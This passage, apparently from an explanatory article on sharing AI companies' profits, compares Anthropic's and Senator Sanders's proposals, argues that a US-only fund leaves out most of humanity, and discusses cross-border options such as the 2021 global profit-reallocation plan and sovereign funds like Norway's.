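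Anthropic wants the accounts now, longer unemployment benefits if unemployment reaches around 10 percent, and possibly new taxes once it exceeds its historical peaks. Waiting to impose large taxes is sensible because the disaster may never happen, but it would leave Congress designing a new tax system during the worst job losses on record, when the companies it wanted to tax were richer than ever. Congress could instead pass the tax now and have it start only if unemployment crossed a set level. Companies would probably fight such a law less today, for the same reason that a windfall clause is cheapest to sign early.

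### Which public?

Sanders said in the Senate that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity", but his fund would pay only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population. A Brazilian novelist whose books helped to train the models would get nothing, even though Americans who had never written anything would get $1,000 each.

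Sanders's tax might even take money away from the rest of the world. It would apply to every shareholder in proportion, so the OpenAI Foundation, whose mission covers all of humanity, would lose half its stake to a fund for the United States. However, the Foundation's first community grants also all went to American groups.

The money would go much further abroad. If Sanders's fund shared its $350 billion a year among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43 a year. Sharing it among only the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would give each of them around $440, or more than a dollar a day. Few American politicians would propose this, because the recipients can't vote for them.

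Ideas for sharing across borders are much less developed than the national ones. Companies could sign windfall clauses, or governments could divide the right to tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to let the countries where very large companies have their customers tax some of those companies' profits. The plan covers a quarter of any profit above 10 percent of revenue. For an AI company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, the sum would be

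0.25 × ($30 billion − $10 billion) = $5 billion

The customers' countries could then tax that $5 billion at their own rates. Even this would favor countries with many paying customers, and Chad would get very little. The plan has not taken effect, and Trump rejected the agreement on his first day back in office in 2025.

Rich countries can buy shares in AI companies. Norway's fund holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each citizen, according to Zuckerman, and it can invest in any AI company listed abroad. Poor countries have no such savings. They would also find it harder to distribute AI profits to their citizens, because only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, such as a pension or unemployment benefit. Anthropic urges governments to build the payment and identity systems needed to do this now, which is good advice, but it doesn't say who should pay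 for them in countries that can't afford them.
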